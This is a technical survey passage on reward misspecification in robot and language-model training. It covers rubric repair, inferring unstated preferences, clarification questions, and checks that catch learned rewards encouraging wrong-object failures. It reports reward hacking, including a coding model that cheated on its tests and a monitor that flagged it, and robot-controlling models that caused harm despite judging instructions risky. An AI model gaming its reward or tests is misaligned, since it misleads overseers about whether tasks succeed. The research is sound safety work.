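Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so gaps in the rubric can't be the whole explanation. Shorter answers and new weights for the criteria recovered almost none. Yang, Guo and colleagues also found that a reweighting method that emphasises the criteria on which answers differ most did worse than leaving the weights alone. A penalty for KL divergence from the initial policy restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to keep the policy from learning much.

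For medical questions, a holistic score worked as well as ProRubric without any grouping. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while grouping the original criteria or scoring them holistically recovered at most 3.2. Because the judge gave one verdict per group, it could more easily accept an answer that met only part of a requirement, which was the most common error Mahmoud and colleagues found. An engineer could instead have the judge mark each criterion separately and combine the marks with a program.

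All the trained policies in the table still gave less appropriate answers than the untrained model. The groups' scores are added, so a policy can make up for failing one group by satisfying others. By contrast, a model trained to imitate the dataset's finished answers reached 66.3. Imitation may therefore be the better choice where good written answers exist, but it requires demonstrations.

### Repairing rubrics with adversarial answers

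In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in the rubric before training starts. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and another confirms the defect. A third revises the rubric so that the answer fails. For example, a rubric that only requires the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia, so the revised rubric also requires the correct location. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

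The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best other method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing a complete bad answer. The number of criteria barely grew, so the repairs mostly made existing criteria more precise.

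Policies trained on the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or formatting. This is indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the team did not track whether reward and answer quality diverged during training. A policy also tries far more answers during training than an attacking model can write in seven rounds, so it may find defects that the attacks missed. Developers could run the same attack on answers from partly trained policies and repair the rubric again before continuing training.

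## Inferring what the instruction leaves unsaid

The instruction "Put the mug on the shelf" doesn't mention the glasses. If a robot treats it as a complete statement of what the user wants, breaking a glass carries no penalty. This damage is a *side effect*, a change the agent causes that the task doesn't require. A reward model that checks only the literal instruction wouldn't penalize it, and neither would a rubric whose author forgot the glasses. The user could add "without breaking the glasses", but would then also have to mention the tablecloth, the cat and everything else in the kitchen.

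An alternative is to treat the instruction as evidence about a hidden reward and update by Bayes' rule:

P(reward | words) ∝ P(words | reward) × P(reward).

The *prior*, P(reward), is how plausible each candidate reward is before the user speaks. The *speaker model*, P(words | reward), is how likely someone with that reward would be to choose those words. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to sum to 1.

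Suppose 5% of users are careless and want only the mug on the shelf, while the other 95% are careful and also mind a broken glass. Careless users give the short instruction, which doesn't mention the glasses, 90% of the time. Careful users give it 60% of the time, because many people don't bother to say the obvious. Multiplying each group's share by its rate gives 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for careless users and 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 for careful ones, so a robot that hears the short instruction should still be 93% sure that the user is careful. If the robot's speaker model instead assumes that careful users leave out the glasses only 2% of the time, the second product falls to 0.019 and the probability to 30%, even though the words and the prior are the same.

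### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this reasoning to a reward that an engineer has written. They assume that the engineer had certain situations in mind and chose a reward that works well there. Let w₀ be the stated weights, w the true weights and M the situations the engineer considered. The likelihood is

P(w₀ | w, M) ∝ exp( β E[ w · φ(ξ) ] ),

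where φ(ξ) lists the features of a trajectory ξ, and E averages over the trajectories an agent would follow in M if it pursued w₀. The number β expresses how good the engineer is at choosing rewards. A stated reward is therefore likely if the behaviour it produces in M scores well under the true reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach a target quickly and should prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer's maps contain no lava, so any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The stated reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was under the prior. If the weights −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely, and crossing one square of lava saves four steps worth 1 point each, the average gain from crossing is 4 points. A robot that maximises expected reward would therefore walk into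 the lava. To avoid this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the trajectory with the best worst case over a sample of plausible weights. With a weight of −10, crossing loses 6 points, so the robot goes around.

In small simulated maps, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally. This was also true when it had no lava detector, only 50 raw sensor readings per square. Results were much worse when the engineer had based the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

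The calculation needs a lot of computing power because it covers every reward the engineer might have written and the behaviour each would produce. One approximation needs no real demonstrations. It finds the best behaviour under w₀ in M, then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

The drawback of planning for the worst case is that the robot avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends the method by asking the designer questions.

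The method also protects only against reward errors about things that were absent from M. If the engineer tested the mug reward on a shelf without glasses, the robot treats the value of a glass as unknown and avoids it. But if the glasses were there and the test robot smashed them, then under the formula the engineer's choice of reward is evidence that broken glasses don't matter. An engineer who didn't look closely at the tests would make the robot more confident in the wrong reward.

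### Requests, instructions and descriptions

An agent can also use a request about one situation to work out what to do in the next. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) studied this with a flight-booking game. One player received a set of weights on eight features, such as airline and price, which were hidden from their partner. That player described the best of three flights, and the partner then had to book flights from new sets. Pairs of online workers played 813 games and produced 2,568 messages.

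In the speaker model, people choose words partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe what they like:

P(words | θ) = α P_action(words | θ) + (1 − α) P_reward(words | θ),

where θ stands for the user's weights. Suppose someone says "the JetBlue flight", and that flight is also the most expensive of the three. One candidate reward favours JetBlue and the other favours expensive flights. Both pick the same flight, so P_action is equal for the two, say 0.5. But a JetBlue fan is much more likely to describe their taste by naming the airline, say 0.8 against 0.1. With α = 0.5, the totals are 0.65 and 0.30, and with equal priors the probability that the user prefers JetBlue is 68%. Looking only at which flight the user wanted would leave it at 50%.

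Lin and colleagues tested the inferred weights on 1,000 new sets of three flights, where guessing would pick the right flight 33% of the time. The full model was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% using only the action term and 57.8% using only the reward term. Most of the gain over the action-only model therefore came from treating the words as descriptions of taste. Knowing three of the eight weights exactly, and nothing about the others, would give 60.2%. A few sentences were thus about as informative as three known preferences, although the test used the games in which the players had communicated best.

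Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, asked when a helpful speaker should give an instruction ("take the spotted red mushroom") and when a description ("blue mushrooms are bad"). Their answer depends on the *horizon* H, the number of choices the listener will make after hearing it. The value of an utterance is

U = (1/H) × present reward + (1 − 1/H) × future reward,

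where the future reward is an average over situations the speaker can't see yet. Suppose an instruction earns 2 points now and 0.2 on each later choice, while a description earns 1 now and 0.8 later. With H = 1 the instruction is better, 2 to 1. With H = 4 the description is better, 0.85 to 0.65.

They then had 99 people act as guides for mushroom-picking tourists, choosing 2,772 utterances from menus. The guides mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those who would go on to others. A listener that took each utterance literally earned an average of 0.79 on future choices. A listener that inferred the horizon and the reward together from the speaker's choice of words earned 0.94. The improvement came mainly from instructions, since a literal listener learns nothing from "take the spotted red one" about any other mushroom.

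This suggests that telling a household robot to "put the mug on the top shelf" is enough while someone is watching, but that a robot working alone all week would benefit more from being told "I'd rather you were slow than broke something".

### What an intact room reveals

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, infer people's preferences from the state a room is in when the robot arrives. If people have used the room for a long time and the vase in the middle is still whole, they have probably been walking around it. The robot can infer that they probably want the vase intact, even if nobody has demonstrated a task or mentioned the vase.

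The method, reward learning by simulating the past, assumes that a person acted in the room for T steps before the robot arrived. It also assumes that she acted nearly rationally, choosing almost at random between equally good actions but nearly always taking one that was much better. The algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the observed state s₀,

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past ending in s₀ | θ),

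and looks for the weights θ that make s₀ most likely. The robot then pursues a weighted sum of these weights and the stated reward.

Suppose a household that doesn't care about its glasses has a 2% chance of breaking one on any day, and a careful household has a 0.1% chance. After 100 days, the chance that no glass has broken is 13% for the careless household and 90% for the careful one, so intact glasses favour carefulness by almost 7 to 1. After 10 days, the ratio is only 1.2 to 1.

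Shah and colleagues compared the method with two penalties for side effects, one for changing anything and one for making states unreachable. The table shows whether the robot behaved as intended in small grid worlds where the stated reward was incomplete.

| What the stated reward omits | Stated reward alone | Penalty for any change | Penalty for unreachable states | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
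| Don't break the vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Don't break a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries | No | No | No | Yes |
| Don't break a vase far from the person's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

When penalized for any change, the robot broke the moving train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. Both penalties also discouraged the robot from using up a battery, although the person wanted that side effect. Simulating the past failed on the distant vase because the person would never have walked near it, so the robot could learn nothing from finding it intact. The robot did avoid that vase when it didn't know where the person had started, because it then had to consider routes that passed the vase.

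The inference also depends on T, the assumed length of the past. If T is too short, almost any reward could explain the room. If T is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid but underestimates what people want, since picking two apples in 100 steps suggests little interest in apples. Even when the inference is correct, people may not want the robot to act on it. A robot asked to shelve a mug should leave the glasses alone, but its owner may not want it to start picking apples. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the robot might put an inferred task ahead of the requested one.

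These experiments also gave the algorithm the exact rules of the environment and handwritten features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models that simulate human actions backwards in time, and reproduced skills in a physics simulator from a single state. But that state came from an optimal policy for the skill, so it was much cleaner evidence than the state of a real kitchen, where some glasses are intact only because nobody uses them.

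### Wrong speakers and missing candidates

A more elaborate speaker model can do worse than a simple one. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compared a robot that assumes the person is deliberately teaching with one that does not. Even when the person was teaching, the robot that assumed so was no more accurate. Similarly, when Sumers and colleagues had their listener assume a fixed horizon, its score fell from 0.94 to 0.91 or 0.83, depending on the horizon. Inferring the horizon from the utterance avoided most of this loss, so it seems better to treat the speaker's intentions as uncertain than to assume them.

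The robot can also be wrong about what the person could have said or done instead. Suppose a user asks for a paper cup because all the glasses are in the dishwasher. A robot that thinks the glasses were available would conclude that the user prefers paper. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies such errors and finds that most are harmful, some far more than others. In the worst case, the person's choice is, under the true reward, the worst of the options the robot thinks were available, so the robot updates towards the opposite of what the person wants.

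Finally, Bayes' rule can only redistribute belief among the candidate rewards it starts with. If none of them has a term for broken glass, no instruction will make the robot avoid breaking it. The blog post *Goal completion* gives the example of a rocket that has to dock at a space station. The agent's reward penalizes delay but has no feature for hard acceleration, which makes the passengers uncomfortable. Its best plan docks in 9 turns, while the experts take 13, which shows that a feature is missing. The post proposes that the agent try features from a short, structured list and ask people about the promising ones, because an unrestricted search would always find some feature that fits the data perfectly.

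Without demonstrations, there is no mismatch to reveal a missing feature, so the feature has to come from another source. Language models are an obvious one because their training text includes a great deal about what people object to.

### Language models as the prior

Recent systems use language models for different parts of Bayes' rule. Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, uses one as the speaker model, which estimates how likely an instruction would be if the person had a given plan in mind. The agent combines this estimate with the person's observed actions. In two simulated domains, its inferences closely matched those of human raters. Ma (2024), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, gets the same probability by having the language model play a person with each candidate goal.

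Both approaches need a list of goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets the list change during the conversation. A user may begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to a vanilla cake for twelve and then add "no dairy". After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals and removes unlikely ones. It then compares the remaining sets in pairs, and a set with α points for wins and β for losses gets the score α/(α + β). The agent acts on sets with a high score and low variance, and can talk to the user about the others. The method improved alignment with users' intentions in shopping, household and coding tasks, but language models simulated the users and graded most of the results, so real users might more often have goals the method doesn't anticipate.

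Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine speech with a physical nudge to the robot or steering wheel. A language model picks out the features that a remark is about, suggests a change μ to each weight and states its confidence. The update for one feature is

new weight = old weight + (σ² ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1),

where ΔΦ is how much the nudge changed the feature, Λ is high for features the remark isn't about, and σ² is low when the model is confident. With Λ = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the suggested change counts for 0.91 of its size and the nudge for 0.09. With σ² = 10, these weights swap. In simulation, the words did nearly all the work, and leaving the nudge out of the update made little difference. With 15 non-expert drivers, however, the combination was clearly more accurate. They often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any feature in the reward.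 A correction is less than a full demonstration, but it does require someone who can steer. *Masked IRL* (2025), which uses a language model to clarify vague instructions, still needs demonstrations.

A model can have the right prior and still fail to act on it. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put twelve general models in control of a simulated robot arm in 91 household scenes where carrying out the instruction would cause harm, such as closing a microwave with a cat in the door's path. When asked directly, ten of the twelve judged more than 87% of the instructions risky, but when acting, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra called 89.0% of the instructions risky and still caused harm in 39.2% of episodes. Across all models, harm was most common when only the image showed the danger (49.7%), compared with 25.2% when the original instruction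 stated it.

In about half of the harmful episodes, the agent never mentioned the danger or the victim in its notes. Having the models reason briefly before acting didn't help, but reminding them that the people and animals were living beings reduced the rate of harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. This suggests asking about risks in a separate query and making the robot wait for the answer. However, Chang and colleagues asked about risks only in dangerous scenes, so it is unclear how often such a check would stop a harmless task.

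Unstated requirements cause trouble outside robotics too. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models 205 simple-sounding requests with hidden constraints, such as privacy or accessibility, and the best model met them in 48.3% of scenarios. Language models also don't reliably update their beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, tested a small model on a flight task in which it saw a user's earlier choices. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as expected by chance. Training on the user's true choices raised agreement to 69%, and training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%. A model trained to copy the assistant has an advantage on this measure, but the result suggests that sensible guesses under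 uncertainty are useful training data.

### Asking the user

A robot that is unsure can also ask, but a question is worth the interruption only if the answer might change what the robot does. Suppose two mugs are equally likely to be the right one, fetching the wrong one loses 10 points, and asking loses 1. Asking then saves 4 points on average. But if the robot is 93% sure that the glasses matter, and going around them loses 1 point, the answer can save only 0.07 points on average, so the robot should go around them without asking.

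*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) values a question by how far the answer moves the agent's belief towards the user's true goal. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, train a language model with a similar reward, the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer after the user replies. If a reply raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. A separate reward term favours asking when the request is ambiguous and penalises asking when it is clear. Prompting alone hadn't worked, because the models either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to help. *CLEAT* (2026), another trained agent, asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases.

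*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that in programming tasks, performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, partly because the answers added irrelevant information. Asking once, in advance, can limit the burden on users. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a language model interviews the user about the tasks a kitchen robot will face, then writes numbered rules such as "Always serve drinks cold, never hot".

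Questions also seem to help more with finishing a task than with avoiding side effects. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise task completion by 15.4 percentage points when the goal is incomplete, but would do little about violated constraints. This is probably because an agent asks about gaps it has noticed. It can see two mugs, but if it never considers the glasses, it won't ask about them. So for side effects, a cautious default and the evidence of an intact room are more promising than waiting for the agent to ask.

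An answer also has to be in a form the policy can use. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026), a real robot arm succeeded in 91.6% of trials when told what to do, but in only 12.4% when told what not to do. Further training on negation raised the second figure to 88.8%. Without such training, a policy may do no better after the reply "don't touch the glasses" than if the user had never mentioned them.

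## Checking a reward before and during training

Before training a policy on a reward, an engineer usually tests the reward on recordings not used to build it and compares its scores with people's judgments. This measures how well the reward works on behaviour like that in the recordings, but training changes the policy's behaviour.

### Why accuracy on recordings is not enough

Suppose a reward model for the mug task scores 10,000 test recordings. In ten of them, the robot holds the mug in front of the camera, and the model gives these a 1 instead of a 0. All its other scores are correct, so its average error is only 0.001. But a policy that holds the mug in front of the camera every time gets a perfect score and never shelves the mug.

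More generally, if a behaviour makes up a share ρ of the recordings and the average error is ε, the error on that behaviour can be as large as ε/ρ. Here ρ and ε are both 0.001, so the error can reach 1.

*Regret* is the gap between the best possible true return and the return the trained policy achieves. According to *CriticHack*'s summary, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that low prediction error in a learned reward does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. The RoboReward experiments did find a strong correlation between reward accuracy and policy success, but only among copies of one model.

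### Success and wrong-object failures can rise together

Engineers also check whether the policy succeeds more often as training goes on. *CriticHack*, an October 2026 study, describes a failure that passes both checks. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. If the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 millimetres further, the attempt counted as a *wrong-object failure*.

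The initial policy, learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The team then trained it by reinforcement learning for 5,040 attempts per run, using Robometer's estimated probability of success as the reward. As a control, they trained the same policy on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They tested every policy on the same 512 starting situations. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over five runs for Robometer and the control and over three for the others.

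| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes increased in all five Robometer runs. Because the control used the same task, starting policy and training method, the reward must have caused the difference. Three more runs with each of these two rewards gave similar results.

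The policies behaved the same way on a real robot arm, without any further training. Over 120 trials each, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the policies trained on Robometer 24.2% and the control policies 10.0%. The 95% interval for the gap between the Robometer and control policies runs from about 4 to 25 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the control, so an engineer who recorded only successes would have concluded that training on Robometer had worked.

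### How an overall score hid the problem

The accuracy check did not reveal the problem because it grouped different kinds of failure together. Accuracy is usually measured by the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Of the 424 failures, however, 352 were attempts in which the robot did neither thing, often making little progress. Robometer told these apart from successes easily, with an AUROC of 0.914. Against the 72 wrong-object failures, its AUROC was only 0.539. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures:

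(352 × 0.914 + 72 × 0.539) / 424 ≈ 0.850.

Robometer's scores reflected the type of task but not which drawer the instruction meant. They fell to almost zero when the team changed the instruction to "pick up the cup". But when the team changed it to "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60).

### How training reweights the initial attempts

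A short calculation explains why both outcomes grew. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the initial policy produces trajectory τ, and r(τ) the reward for the whole trajectory. Training with a KL penalty looks for the distribution π that maximises

E_π[ r(τ) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Now define

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp( r(τ)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(τ) = β log( π*(τ)/π₀(τ) ) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, π₀ cancels and leaves

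β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is π*. Training therefore multiplies each trajectory's initial probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

An outcome's share therefore grows if its average multiplier is above the average for all attempts. When optimisation is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the outcome's share grows if its mean reward is above the overall mean. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief.

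In the drawer example, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. For simplicity, the table treats the reward as constant within each outcome.

| Outcome | Initial share | Reward | Multiplier at 1/β = 2 | Share at 1/β = 2 | Share at 1/β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% | 61% |
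| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% | 37% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% | 2% |

Robometer scores successes only slightly higher than wrong-object failures. Both become more common during training because they score far above the other failures they replace. A reward can therefore encourage a failure even if it scores that failure below success.

Real scores vary within each outcome, and this variation matters more as optimisation gets stronger, because the highest scores then dominate. *CriticHack* reports this effect in a separate experiment with a policy that could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise to steer its movements. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

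The formula also assumes that training can change the probability of each trajectory freely, which a real policy can't do, and that no new behaviour appears. Its predictions were still a reasonable guide. When the team reweighted the 512 actual attempts, using their individual scores, to match the increase in reward during training, the formula predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. The actual increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over all eight runs.

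The size of reward differences matters too. If every success scored 0.51 and every failure 0.50, the ranking would be perfect, but at 1/β = 2 the odds of success would rise by only 2%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, with a common training method, even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow if its scores are too close together.

### A check before training

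Because the rule needs only the initial policy's attempts, an engineer can apply it before training:

1. Run the initial policy once on a fixed set of starting situations.
2. Label each attempt as a success or as a particular kind of failure, such as "wrong object" or "broken glass".
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward.
4. For each kind of failure, compare its mean score with the mean score of the attempts it competes with.
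5. If the failure scores higher, repair the reward and return to step 3. Otherwise, start training.

The attempts that a failure competes with depend on the task. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so the study compared it with the overall mean. In the study's other task, the robot had to put a red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the red cube.

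*CriticHack* ran the check in nine studies and predicted correctly each time, making seven of the nine predictions before training. The last column shows the percentage of wrong-object failures before and after training.

| Task and reward | Mean for wrong object | Mean for competing attempts | Predicted increase | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14 → 25 |
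| Drawer, RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14 → 26 |
| Drawer, Robometer recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14 → 25 |
| Drawer in a second layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17 → 20 |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14 → 16 |
| Stacking, decoy in second position, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20 → 69 |
| Stacking, decoy in first position, Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18 → 0 |
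| Stacking, decoys of two colours, Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18 → 0 |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20 → 0 |

The stacking results are the most convincing. Robometer gave higher scores when the robot stacked the cube from the second position, whichever cube it was. As a result, training taught the robot to stack the decoy in 69% of attempts with the cubes in one arrangement, and in none with the cubes swapped.

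The check can also give a wrong prediction. With the decoy in the first position, its mean score was 0.52, well above the mean of 0.34 for all attempts. An engineer who compared these two numbers would have predicted that the failure would become more common, but it disappeared. Choosing the right comparison took some knowledge of how the policy behaved.

The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A program can label the outcomes in a simulator, and a person can label a few hundred videos from a real robot. When the team scored the initial policy's real-robot videos, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 overall, so the check would have given the right warning on the real robot too.

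The check can't detect a failure that never appears in those attempts. Suppose the initial policy holds the mug in front of the camera in 0.5% of attempts. A sample of 120 attempts would miss this behaviour more than half the time, and a sample of 512 would miss it about 8% of the time. If the behaviour scored 1 and the other attempts scored as in the drawer example, its share would grow to only about 2% at 1/β = 2, but to 39% at 1/β = 10. The check is therefore most useful for short training runs, and longer runs also need monitoring.

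### Repairing the reward

On the drawer task, the unwanted reward came from moving an object the instruction did not mention. The team removed this reward by *re-rendering*. After each attempt, a program copied the simulator's state at each of the eight moments that Robometer scores, put every object not named in the instruction back where it had started, redrew the images and sent them to Robometer. In the new images, a robot that had pulled out the upper drawer seemed to have achieved nothing.

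This lowered the mean score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19 and barely changed the score for successes. Training on the re-rendered reward then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as the control. In the stacking task, success rose from 19% to 82% and the robot never stacked the decoy. On the real arm, the wrong-object rate was 10.8%. None of this required labels.

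Simpler repairs failed. Redrawing the images without moving anything back made no difference. Withholding the reward whenever another object had moved more than a millimetre was too strict, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer. Training on that rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

Re-rendering needs a simulator, and it could make side effects worse. If the instruction is only "put the mug on the shelf", the program would restore a broken glass before passing the scene to the reward model. Re-rendering is a good fix when the reward model gives credit for the wrong object, but it can't replace a penalty for damage.

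Another option is to train a success classifier on labelled attempts from the actual task. Starting from a different policy on the second drawer layout, the team multiplied Robometer's score by the output of a classifier trained on 384 labelled attempts. Success rose by 15.5 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. The classifier alone did equally well, so the general reward model added nothing on this task.

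### Measuring outcomes that the reward does not see

During training, the most informative safeguard is to stop at intervals, test the current policy and count each kind of outcome using information that is not part of the reward. This could be the drawers' positions in a simulator, or a person's labels or footage from a second camera when using a real robot. On the drawer task, these counts would have revealed the problem while the reward and the success rate were still rising.

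The counts need enough attempts to be reliable. If wrong-object failures rise from 14% to 20%, with 512 attempts before and after, the increase is about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference and would probably stand out. With 120 attempts each, it is only 1.2 times the standard error and could easily be chance. The counts also depend on how attempts are categorized. Robometer training also increased the share of attempts that opened both drawers by 5.1 points, and these counted as successes.

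For language models, a monitor can read the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built such a monitor on a coding model that almost never cheated on its tests, using text by another model, some of which described cheating. They then applied the unchanged monitor to a later version of the coding model that often cheated after reinforcement learning. Of 553 answers, the monitor flagged all those that fixed rules had labelled as cheating, plus 14 others, ten of which contained reasoning about an exploit.

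This allows a detector to be built before the failure occurs, but someone has to anticipate the failure well enough to describe it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used the monitor to guide training, which kept cheating near zero. However, a monitor that guides training becomes part of what the model optimises, so checking the result requires a separate measure.

### Distance from the initial policy

The KL divergence from the initial policy is easy to compute and needs no labels. A high value is a rough warning that the policy has moved beyond the behaviour on which the engineer tested the reward. Penalising this divergence also slows the policy's exploitation of flaws in the reward.

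But it measures how far a policy has moved, not whether the change is good. On the second drawer layout, policies trained on the success classifier ended up moving further than those trained on Robometer (2.45 per decision versus 2.15), yet only the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often. Stopping the Robometer runs earlier would have limited both the damage and the benefit. After a quarter of the training, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points and success by only 1.1.

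A KL penalty can also fail completely if the reward has rare but enormous errors. Suppose one behaviour has a probability of one in a million and a mistaken reward of 1,000. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 10 to the expected reward but only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the penalty offers no protection against these *heavy-tailed* errors, although the reward models it examined did not have them. A reward that can't exceed 1, such as Robometer's success probability, rules out this problem, but the drawer results show that smaller errors are enough to cause harm.

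### Fresh labels

An engineer can also collect new labels on the current policy's behaviour and retrain the reward model, so that it learns from the attempts that exploited its earlier version. VICE also trains on the policy's own attempts, but it labels all of them as negatives, including the successes. New labels mark the successes correctly.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with small language models over four rounds. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger reward model picked the better answer in place of a person. They trained a new small reward model on these choices, then used it to train the policy. After one round, the larger model gave negative scores to policies that had moved far from their starting point. After four rounds, it still gave positive scores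 to policies at the same distance.

Keeping the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from its initial state each round made the results more reliable. Policies that had already exploited a reward model were hard to correct with further training. Even with the best choices, the gains flattened after three rounds and some exploitation remained after four.

Labels from real people would take longer to collect and cost more than those from a simulated labeller, and they would contain different mistakes. The engineer also has to ask the right question. If they ask only whether the middle drawer is open, they won't learn that the robot opened the upper one too.

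### Stopping rules

Since the true reward often rises before it falls, stopping at the right moment would avoid the damage. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found a rule that guarantees this. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and measure the disagreement between the learned reward and the true one as an angle θ. Training should stop when

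gain in learned reward / change in behaviour < sin(θ) × size of the learned reward.

With θ = 30°, training stops when each unit of change in behaviour increases the learned reward by less than half the maximum possible amount. Training further would lower at least one reward within 30° of the learned one, and that reward might be the true one.

In small simulated environments, the true reward declined in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it. However, the rule often stops training while the true reward is still rising, and on average it loses between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward, depending on the environment. It also needs an upper limit on θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real disagreement exceeds that limit. Estimating θ requires some access to the true reward, such as expert judgments, and measuring the change in behaviour takes substantial resources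 for a robot with camera images.

Before training, an engineer could set a limit for each kind of failure, such as no more than 5 percentage points above its initial rate. This would have stopped the main runs on Robometer. It would probably have missed the smaller increase on the second drawer layout, which averaged 3.8 points, so for a failure that breaks glasses, the limit should be tighter and the test should include more attempts. A simpler rule, stopping when measured success starts to fall, would not have stopped the main drawer runs before the damage, because success was higher at the end than at the start.
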